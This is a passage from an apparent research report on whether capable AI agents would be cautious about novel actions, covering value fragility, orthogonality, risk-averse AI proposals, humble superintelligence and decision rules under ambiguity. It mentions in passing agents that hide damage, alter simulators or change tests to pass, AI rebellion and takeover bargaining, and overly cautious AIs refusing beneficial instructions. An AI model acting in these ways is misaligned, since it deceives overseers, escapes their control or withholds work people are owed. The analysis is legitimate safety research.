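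The agent can also lower the 5% by hiding the damage, which may be easier than preventing it. The grid agent did something similar when it altered the simulator. Rebound therefore protects people best against harm that is quick, visible and hard to conceal. Ozone loss, however, builds up over time and affects people far from where the particles were released. Pressure from rivals would weaken the protection further.

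### Does a slightly wrong goal lead to extremes?

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind move too quickly from a flawed goal to a disastrous one. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to some terrible outcome, or value something else so highly that feasible amounts of it outweigh that outcome. Thorstad writes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He is writing about AIs that seek power, but the point applies equally to reckless ones.

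The website example supports him. If its objective gives diversity and well-being half the weight they deserve, the ranking ends at a total of about 19, close to the best possible 20. At a tenth of the proper weight, the total is about 15.5, and if they are left out it is 14.1. Giving something too little weight does limited damage as long as the agent still gives it a fair amount. The theorem about unmentioned features describes the extreme case, where the weight is zero.

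Other errors don't fade so gradually. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. It can send both trains straight on, make either one turn, or make both turn, which causes a crash. Its values match people's exactly in the three cases without a crash, but it gives the crash the highest score. An agent that chose at random would cause a crash one time in four, while this one always would. The paper proves that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, an objective that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic.

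That result concerns which objectives are possible and does not establish how likely training is to produce one. A process that learned from human judgments would be unlikely to rate train crashes above everything else. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation, for instance with quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of their options. At the junction, a quantilizer that chose from the top half would still crash the trains half the time. The method works only if disasters are rare among the options that score well.

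A more natural error is to reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small mistaken reward of this kind can leave an agent stuck. In its example, the agent stays at the intermediate goal because trying to reach the real one earns less on average under the faulty objective. Thorstad mentions a similar case from practice, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

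Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that a language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, a scenario borrowed from Stuart Russell. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons.

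This is the strongest objection to the argument from indifference, and it has broader implications than Thorstad draws from it. An AI that cares about people's health has a reason to investigate ozone even if nobody has mentioned it, because losing ozone would harm them. Its uncertainty about ozone then matters to its goal, so all the earlier reasons for caution apply.

The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence that an AI would behave like this, though. Thorstad's question named the harm, so the model only had to reject it. An AI choosing a particle would have to look for a harm nobody had pointed out, even if that set back its task. Giving the right answer is also easier than acting on it. Marklund and colleagues cite reports of AI agents that tried to score better by changing the tests their code had to pass, and those agents could presumably have explained why that is cheating. Thorstad's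 reply is weakest against a goal with no upper limit, because enough progress on it could outweigh any fixed concern for people.

### Does training produce an agent like this?

The theorems describe an agent with one objective, fixed in advance and pursued as far as possible. In practice, developers train models on several signals at once, keep them close to an earlier model, stop training early and then usually freeze the result. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model doesn't explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it did. Neth adds that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results cover where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it gets there.

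The theorems are a poor guide to what present models will do, but a better explanation of why present practice has worked as well as it has. Under Goldilocks' Law, optimisation should be limited, and staying close to an earlier model and stopping early both limit it. But nobody knows how much further optimisation can go before it starts to do harm, and developers have strong reasons to keep optimising.

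Designers can also change the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can steadily gain from a robot with an incomplete objective if they keep updating the objective to include the features that matter most at the time. The result requires that the robot not waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to react, or stop them from changing its objective. If the robot is free to wreck a feature its objective leaves out for a tiny gain, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

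They also propose requiring the AI to leave every unmentioned feature as it was. This gives it a reason to predict its effects on those features, which it lacks when it is indifferent to them. An AI that must keep ozone constant has to find out what its particle does to ozone, and wait to act until it knows. Such a rule is hard to write because it must cover a long list of features that nobody has drawn up. Keeping all of them constant would also rule out sulphur, which is known to damage ozone.

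For the climate AI, the limit on speed may be the most practical of these conditions, because a gradual release would give the government time to notice falling ozone and change the AI's instructions.

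## The view that values decide, whatever the intelligence

Thorstad's reply to the argument from indifference depends on what an AI cares about and hardly at all on how intelligent it is. The third view generalizes this point, holding that two equally capable agents with the same beliefs about what every action would do can still make opposite choices, because caution is a preference. On this view, a highly capable agent may or may not keep to familiar actions, just as a highly skilled driver may or may not drive slowly, and capability doesn't determine which.

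### Any goal with any level of skill

This view comes from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so an extremely intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what this report means by capability.

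The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every fact there is without acquiring a new desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have some other desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks such a preference irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still plan flawlessly. An attitude to risk seems to be the same kind of preference, though a much less strange one.

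The thesis concerns which agents are possible and leaves open which ones people will build. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals. *General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, that people who could build a human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the lesson that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare.

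The systems theorist Francis Heylighen objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. He also doubts that any real intelligence could keep values and knowledge separate. The open world offers far more possible actions and consequences than any computer could examine, and an agent without values could not tell which were relevant.

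Heylighen is probably right about where language models get their values, but this does little to show that capable models will be cautious. Human writing describes both gamblers and worriers, and a model that has learned from it could imitate either. An agent does need some way to narrow its search to what is relevant, but a goal such as cooling the planet can do that while leaving out the ozone layer. Heylighen himself concludes that the real challenge is to get models to apply the ethical values they have learned.

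### One choice, four agents

Suppose a familiar action gives an agent 60 for certain, while a novel intervention gives it 200 or nothing at even odds. Everyone knows these odds, which sets aside the separate matter of how agents feel about unknown ones. A risk-neutral agent compares 60 with an average of 100 and takes the novel action. A second agent is risk-averse, and its utility for ending up with an amount $w$ is

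$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

Under this function, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The certain 60 has a utility of 0.451. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.432, half the utility of 200, which is the same as that of a certain 57 or so. So this agent keeps to the familiar action. Both agents have the same information, and neither has made a mistake.

Now suppose the novel action also has a 30% chance of doing 200 of harm to other people. An agent that ignores harm to others faces the same payoffs as before, so the risk-neutral one still acts and the risk-averse one still holds back. If the risk-neutral agent counts the harm in full, the novel action is worth $100 - 0.3 \times 200 = 40$, and it too stays with the familiar action. It would make the same choice if it gave the harm any weight above two-thirds.

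The example can also be reversed. Suppose the familiar action causes 60 of harm to other people every time and the novel one is harmless. A risk-averse agent that ignores the harm will choose the familiar action because it is reliable. An agent that counts the harm will value that action at zero and choose the novel one, whatever its attitude to risk.

| Agent | No harm to others | Novel action may harm others | Familiar action harms others |
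|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, ignores harm | Novel | Novel | Novel |
| Risk-averse, ignores harm | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Risk-neutral, counts harm | Novel | Familiar | Novel |
| Risk-averse, counts harm | Familiar | Familiar | Novel |

The agents that ignore harm do the same thing in every case, so other people are safe only when the action these agents prefer happens to be harmless. Their attitude to risk determines only which kind of accident they cause. In the climate example, a risk-averse AI that ignored the ozone layer would probably choose sulphur, whose damage to ozone is well established.

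Capability still matters because it raises the chance that a novel action works. The risk-averse agent switches to the novel action once that chance passes about 52%, so values alone determine which agents choose it only when the agents face the same odds.

Rationality may also slightly favour predictable choices. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality alone biases it towards choices that leave less up to chance. This bias means only that the agent is more likely to make such a choice than if it picked at random, and the difference could be tiny. An agent can also leave less to chance by removing whatever makes the world hard to predict, including people.

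### Training an AI to dislike gambles

If caution is a preference, developers may be able to instil it. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for this in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They worry mainly about an AI that has unintended goals and considers rebelling. If a risk-neutral AI had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperative. A risk-averse AI would accept far less.

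They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, the attitude of an agent whose utility function is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the aversion. The risk-averse agent in the example above has this attitude with $\alpha = 0.01$, and Forethought uses the same value with $w$ in dollars. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that its developers have only a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. It will cooperate for about $394, however much it could win by rebelling. Spread out as a wage, that is about 10 cents a day. With an aversion 10,000 times weaker, the price is about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable worker.

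One reason for choosing this function is its ceiling. Utility never exceeds 1, so beyond a certain point a larger prize cannot make up for a lower chance of winning it. Another is that the agent's present wealth has no effect on its choices. If it already has an amount $b$, then

$$1 - u(w + b) = e^{-\alpha b}\,\bigl(1 - u(w)\bigr)$$

so every option's distance from the ceiling shrinks in the same proportion and their order stays the same. The AI therefore does not become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can tell which choices to reward without knowing how much it thinks it owns.

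Forethought argues that a clever agent need not reason its way out of such an attitude, because these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Nobody can therefore exploit them with the usual series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money. With many kinds of risk aversion, an agent that refuses a favourable bet once would accept a long run of them, because luck tends to even out, but this agent would not. Over 100 choices between 60 and the gamble, the novel action would bring in 10,000 on average against 6,000, and would fall behind less than once in 10,000 such runs. The agent would still take the familiar action every time, since it values the 100 independent gambles at only about 5,660.

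Thornley and MacAskill admit that such preferences seem unwise to them. Their admission supports the orthogonality thesis, because an attitude can seem foolish to people and still contain no inconsistency for a more intelligent agent to correct.

The proposal protects people better against rebellion than against recklessness, because the AI is risk-averse only about its own resources, which don't include the ozone layer. Forethought compares the AI to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Developers could partly solve the problem by using pay to encourage caution instead, cutting the climate AI's pay if ozone levels fell. But this works only if they can measure the loss and trace it to the AI, and the fear of being shut down is limited as a deterrent for the same reason. Cutting pay also requires the AI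 to apply an aversion learned from small bets to enormous ones, which language models have so far done substantially but imperfectly.

### When caution itself does harm

More risk aversion is not always safer. Forethought considers an AI that can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it cooperates. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.07 it steals, because it then cares mostly about getting some money rather than none. As in the reversed example, the harmful action is the more reliable one.

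A more serious problem is that the function is bounded above but not below. No gain can have a utility above 1, while a loss of 2,000 has a utility of about −485 million when $\alpha$ is 0.01. The agent would therefore give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000.

This kind of risk aversion becomes dangerous in an AI that cares only about human welfare. The AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people a great deal, because following it would add a tiny risk of a hellish future. Forethought warns that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent fates worse than extinction. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise combining this risk aversion with a goal such as following instructions within set limits, rather than with maximising welfare without constraints.

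The most risk-averse agent may be the first to try something untested if the familiar option has a small chance of ending in disaster. For example, a climate AI could release the new particle to reduce the risk of the ice sheets suddenly collapsing.

### Goals without a ceiling

An agent whose goal has no ceiling has the opposite fault. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk about joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines AIs that want to make copies of a certain genome, up to a limit of $n$. If $n$ is small, the AI would rather have a trillionth of the universe for certain than a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough to reach the limit. If $n$ is as many copies as the universe could hold, it prefers the 10% chance. If $n$ is vastly larger still, it may stake everything on a tiny chance, say one in $10^{20}$, that undiscovered physics would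 give it access to far more resources. These AIs could be equally intelligent and differ only in the value of $n$.

An agent can easily reason its way into long shots of this kind. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that works less than once in $10^{21}$ times, and the person dies that night.

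Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are has one of three unwelcome features. It may be what they call reckless, and recommend giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize. This is a narrower sense of the word than pressing on despite possible harm. A theory may instead be what they call timid, and sometimes refuse even a tiny drop in the probability of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

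An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. For any sure payoff $x$ and any nonzero probability $p$, some prize $y$ is worth more than $1/p$ times as much as $x$. A chance $p$ of winning $y$ then has a higher expected value than $x$ for certain, so the agent takes the long shot. An upper limit prevents this but makes the agent timid, as with an AI designed to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Because that AI's utility has no lower limit, it is also what Beckstead and Thomas call negatively reckless, meaning that it would accept a large certain loss to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently larger one.

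Timid theories have problems too. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and taking one life from the failure case, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may judge this no better than the original raffle, in which case it has to reject at least one change that looked clearly good. An upper limit on value can also make the value of helping people here depend on how many good lives exist in distant galaxies.

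Beckstead and Thomas argue that even an agent that is unsure about its values will be reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory of value and weighs rival theories by expected utility, as many philosophers recommend.

So every attitude to risk has some odd results, but timidity seems the easier fault for other people to live with, at least in an AI without an unbounded fear of bad outcomes. A timid AI will pass up some very good long shots, whereas an AI with an unbounded goal might risk everything people have on one.

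One proposal from the online debate about AI safety is to forbid goals that grow with scale, whether as final aims or as steps towards them. This would rule out maximising profit, since there is always more to gain, but allow finding a cure for cancer, which can be finished. An AI with a limited goal would gain little from seizing the world and would have no reason to gamble on unfamiliar physics. The line is hard to draw, though, because finding the cure with the highest possible success rate has no obvious finishing point, and writing a plan to maximise profit is a limited task that contains an unlimited goal. A limited goal also would not make an AI care about side effects. An AI told to cool the planet by exactly one degree could still ignore damage to the ozone layer.

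### Asking before acting

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes building caution into how an AI acts rather than how it values results. A humble AI would allow a significant chance that someone who disagrees with it is right, just as a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students can accept that one of them may have understood a passage better than she does. It would test an intervention on a small scale, wait to see the results, and reassess. It would also seek the approval of people and other AIs before acting, without manipulating them.

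Schwitzgebel argues that if everyone acts on their own calculations, any one person can decide for the world. If 99% of people think a project would be harmful but any one person can carry it out, the remaining 1% will decide for everyone. He also appeals to Edmund Burke, who thought that old institutions had been tested by time and that sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee. If several superintelligent AIs existed, he adds, none could reliably foresee what the others would do, so even the most capable would have reason to go slowly.

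An AI like this would run a small trial and consult the people who faced the 30% chance of harm before choosing between 60 and the gamble. That covers a gap in the risk-aversion proposal, since those people would get a say even if the AI's goal left them out. The drawback is delay, because governments might never agree about the stratosphere, and the planet would go on warming in the meantime. Schwitzgebel thinks developers could probably design such an AI, but he does not describe how they would train it.

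One of Schwitzgebel's models is the Daoist who lets the world take its course, and he imagines a superintelligence that views people much as a nature lover views wild animals. Such an AI might disturb the world as little as possible and still ignore what people want. A commenter, Jared Harris, replied to Schwitzgebel that this attitude could slide into preserving something beautiful against the wishes of the people who are part of it, or into secretly manipulating them. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

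### Good values can still gamble with everyone

Even an AI that counts everyone's losses in full may take large risks. A skier who values her life still skis, knowing that it slightly raises her chance of dying. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted people to flourish could accept a small risk of human extinction in return for a large benefit. Over 1,000 projects, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be nearly 10%.

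In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a much larger risk. He asks whether people should build superintelligence at all, and compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. His simplest model assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If launching it kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy as long as

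$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, waiting is often the better choice in his models, typically for less than ten years. He also considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Including them could greatly lower the acceptable risk, because they would lose everything in an extinction.

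The answer also depends on attitudes to risk. With the two lifespans held fixed, applying the earlier utility function with $\alpha = 0.01$ to years of life instead of dollars lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to about 67%. With risk aversion five times as strong, it is about 14%. The forecasts and the concern for human life are the same in each case.

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk for herself, while a launch would impose it on people who would have refused. Adding up everyone's expected years gives those refusals no weight. To respect them, an AI would need a further value, such as Schwitzgebel's requirement to seek the approval of others, and it would then sometimes decline gambles that would have succeeded.

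## Does reason require caution when probabilities are unknown?

The four agents knew the odds of the gamble that divided them, so only their values could explain their different choices. The odds of novel interventions are rarely known. If there were a single rational way to choose without probabilities, a sufficiently intelligent agent would presumably find it and follow it. If that way favoured familiar actions, capable agents would be cautious whatever they valued.

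The leading candidate is the maxmin rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal foundation in 1989. An agent that follows it does not settle on one probability for each state of the world. It keeps a set $C$ of all the probabilities it considers possible, works out the expected utility of an action under each, and judges the action by the lowest:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\, u(a, s)$$

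The agent then takes the action with the highest $V$. When $C$ contains only one set of probabilities, this is ordinary expected utility.

### When standing still is unsafe

Suppose a familiar action yields 40 for certain. A novel action yields 100 or nothing, and the agent knows only that the chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.8. A maxmin agent values the novel action at 20, its lowest possible expected value, and chooses the familiar one. An agent that assigns the midpoint probability, 0.5, values the novel action at 50 and chooses it. Expected utility theory doesn't require the midpoint, though, and an agent that put the chance below 0.4 would choose the familiar action.

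Now suppose that the familiar action is also uncertain, and yields 100 with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The maxmin agent values it at 10 and switches to the novel action, which it still values at 20. The midpoint agent values both at 50 and has no preference. The maxmin agent therefore prefers a familiar action only when its worst case is better than the novel action's. A climate AI using maxmin would release the new particle if it thought continued warming might lead to something worse than anything the particle could do.

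*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says that regulators are tempted to eliminate the worst-case scenario when they cannot assign probabilities, and suggests that AI may be one such problem. But forbidding something also has a worst case, so a regulator who considers only the worst case of allowing it has applied the rule to just one of the two options.

A softer version of the rule gives weight $\alpha$ to the worst expected result and $1 - \alpha$ to the best. The novel action in the first example is then worth $20\alpha + 80(1 - \alpha)$, which beats the certain 40 unless $\alpha$ is above two-thirds. Most people's $\alpha$ seems to be well below that. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets, only one of which would pay out. They knew that one asset had a one-in-three chance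 of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. Their choices fitted expected utility about as well as choices in a matching experiment where all the chances were known. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was typically just above one-half, which means a mild aversion to ambiguity. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 0.55 would value the novel action at 47 and take it.

The participants also differed widely. The softened maxmin rule better described about 43% of them, while about 45% looked more like people who use a single set of probabilities. People's behavior cannot establish what reason requires, but these results give no sign that people converge on one rule.

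Some philosophers favour a more permissive principle, the maximality rule, under which an agent may choose any action unless some alternative does better under every probability in the set. The novel action in the first example does better if its chance of success is 0.8, but the familiar one does better if that chance is 0.2, so the agent may choose either. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies the rule to the indirect effects of our actions, which are hugely important and almost impossible to foresee. He concludes that many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists are hard to reconcile with the rule. If the maximality rule is correct, reason permits caution but does not require it.

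### The case that the rule is a mistake

In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) argues that following the maxmin rule doesn't make an agent cautious in any useful sense. He describes a game with two boxes, each with drawers A and B. You must open one drawer without knowing which box you face. Drawer B pays $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. Drawer A in the first box loses $1,000 with 99% probability, but it pays more than $99,200 the other 1% of the time, so its average payoff is higher than drawer B's.

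Most people would open drawer B. The maxmin agent judges the first box to be worse, plans as if it faces that box, and opens drawer A because that drawer has the higher average there. It almost always loses $1,000. The agent assumes the worst about which box it faces because it has no probabilities for that, but it takes risks freely wherever it knows the odds. Soares concludes that it is too defensive about some of its uncertainty and as reckless as anyone else about the rest.

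In his second example, a tennis match has already been played. You know that one of the two players, Anabel or Zara, was almost certain to win, but you have no idea which. A bookmaker offers you odds of a billion to one on whichever player you choose. If you treat the chance that Anabel won as either 0 or 1, without assigning a probability to either value, the worst case of betting on either player is that you lose your stake, so the maxmin rule requires you to refuse both bets.

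Soares thinks caution should come from an agent's utilities instead, as it does for the risk-averse agent described earlier. He would turn down a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff if it carried a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $898, because losing that much would hurt him more than the extra money would help. An agent that maximises expected utility can also expect the worst when it faces an opponent, because it has evidence that someone is working against it.

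He does allow the maxmin rule as a rough guide for people, who tend to be overconfident and to be offered bets by con artists. A commenter on his post gave an example. Someone tosses a coin, looks at it and offers you a bet on heads. You may think the chance of heads is one-half and still be right to decline, because the offer is evidence about the coin. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, explain Ellsberg's urn results in much the same way. They suggest people have learned to avoid unknown odds because opponents can manipulate the odds, and carry the habit over to an urn that nobody is manipulating.

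These arguments weigh against the claim that reason requires the maxmin rule. They also suggest that a capable agent would be right to act as if it followed the rule when it deals with others who know more than it does. This reason for caution could apply when a firm wants to sell the climate AI a particle, since the firm might be trying to take advantage of the AI, but it doesn't apply to the atmosphere.

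A drawback of Soares's remedy is that an agent that maximises expected utility has to assign a probability to the particle wrecking the ozone layer, and its decision can depend on that probability even when the agent has very little evidence for it.

### Agents that abandon their own plans

A deeper problem is that the maxmin agent can approve a plan and then want to abandon it. In the tennis bet, it could toss a fair coin and back whichever player the coin picks. Whoever won the match, a $1 stake would have an expected gain of about $500 million, so the agent approves of the plan. But once the coin has picked Anabel, the worst case is losing the dollar, so the agent wants to back out.

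Al-Najjar and Weinstein work through several such cases using another of Ellsberg's urns. It holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the other 80 red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

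The maxmin agent would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on red or yellow than on black or yellow. In each comparison, both bets pay the same if yellow is drawn, so on the usual view yellow should make no difference. The statistician Leonard Savage made this a condition of rational choice, called the sure-thing principle, and expected utility theory depends on it.

Suppose a yellow ball wins whether the agent chooses black or red, and the agent makes that choice after hearing whether the ball is yellow. It plans to choose red, because a bet on red or yellow is worth 6.67. If it then hears that the ball is not yellow, the chance of black could be anything from one-third to 1, and the chance of red anything from zero to two-thirds. Black is now worth at least 3.33 and red might be worth nothing, so the agent switches to black. It ends up with the bet on black or yellow,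 which it had ranked below the bet on red or yellow.

An agent can deal with this in several ways, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to all of them. If it doesn't foresee the switch, it will turn down a free bet on black or yellow, pay a small fee for the chance to choose later, and end up with the same bet minus the fee, which is worse whatever the colour of the ball. If it does foresee the switch, it would give up as much as 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

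The agent could also keep to its plan by adjusting its beliefs, but then money it has already spent would affect its choices. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent spends 3 beforehand. It spends the 3, since 6.67 minus 3 is more than the 3.33 it can get from black alone, and chooses red when it learns that the ball is not yellow. If the price had been 4, it would have kept its money and chosen black after the same news. The remaining bets are the same in both cases, apart from the 3 it can't recover.

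Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person would find such choices "absurd and embarrassing". The economist Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that he does not find them so. He argues that a theory of choice under ambiguity can have any two of three attractive features, but not all three. The features are that the theory can represent any attitude to ambiguity, that choices depend only on what can still happen, and that agents carry out the plans they make. Expected utility has the last two because it leaves no room for an aversion to ambiguity.

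He also denies that the agent that refuses to hear about the ball dislikes information. He compares it to a smoker who throws away her cigarettes because she knows what she will do if she keeps them. If the agent could bind itself to its plan, hearing the news would never make it worse off. In a variation of the urn game, an agent that can bind itself uses the news to raise its worst expected payoff from 3.33 to 6.67, while one that cannot stays at 3.33.

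Siniscalchi's reply seems enough to show that an ambiguity-averse agent need not be confused, but it is less reassuring about how such an agent would behave. Much of the earlier case for caution depended on option value, the benefit of waiting to learn more. An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information, but a maxmin agent sometimes does. A maxmin climate AI might decline to run a small trial of the particle because it expected the results to make it abandon a plan it now prefers.

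### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, an ambitious attempt from AI safety to repair the maxmin rule, starts from a weakness in the Bayesian alternative. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it on evidence by Bayes' rule. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of its hypotheses is true. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, point out that an advanced AI cannot meet this condition, because the world contains the AI itself, and perhaps other agents more complex than it is, so no hypothesis it can compute describes the world completely. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), gives the same motivation.

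In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be incomplete, stating, for instance, that every other digit in a sequence is zero and leaving the rest open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of possible worlds. The agent chooses as if an opponent, whom Diffractor and Kosoy call Murphy, would then pick the worst world in the set.

To stop the agent from abandoning its plans, they change how it updates. In one of their examples, the agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probability for which world it is in.

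Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. This plan is worth 0.5 in the first world and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin has a worst case of 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer could earn 1 or nothing, so it has no reason to stick to the plan.

The remedy is to keep a record of what the agent would have earned on average from the branch that did not happen. That is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now gives totals of 1 and 0.25, and saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are again 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent says "tails" as planned. In general, each possible world gets a score of the form

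$$\lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b$$

where $\mu$ is the probability distribution over what can still happen, $f$ is the payoff, $\lambda$ is the weight left on that world after the evidence, and $b$ is the value carried over from branches that the evidence has ruled out.

In Siniscalchi's terms, the agent keeps its plans and its aversion to ambiguity but gives up the idea that only what can still happen matters. In the urn example, even after learning that the ball is not yellow, it would choose red if yellow would have paid and black if not. Anyone who objected to letting money already spent affect a choice will object to this too.

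In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems. In one test it chose repeatedly between two options. The first paid out with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and the chances could change at every step in unknown ways. The agent always took the second, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would have kept doing so even if the first had paid better every time, because an adversary could have been luring it.

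Their most telling test offered two options, one that paid out 70% of the time and another that paid out 30% of the time. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying option occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with one. When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding an option that was nearly always safe, so its typical loss compared with the best possible policy was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

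The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has listed "confidently wrong predictions about the harm that some actions could yield" among the things people cannot risk from a superintelligence. The trap test shows how large the losses from such predictions can be, but it is weaker evidence that avoiding them takes a new decision rule. The reported losses imply that taking the trapped option lost about 9.6 per turn on average, while taking the same option in a safe world gained 0.4. A Bayesian agent would therefore have avoided the option if it had given risky worlds a probability of just over 4%. This supports Soares's view that ordinary expected utility becomes cautious when the losses are large enough.

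### An agent that respects precedent

We have not yet said where the set of probabilities comes from, though a maxmin agent's behaviour depends heavily on it. An agent whose set is too narrow is reckless, while one whose set includes everything imaginable has no grounds for choosing, because every action has a terrible worst case. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) let the agent's own beliefs determine the set.

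Their agent is an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every model of the world in a very large class and updates these probabilities with experience. To choose a plan, it takes the models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest.

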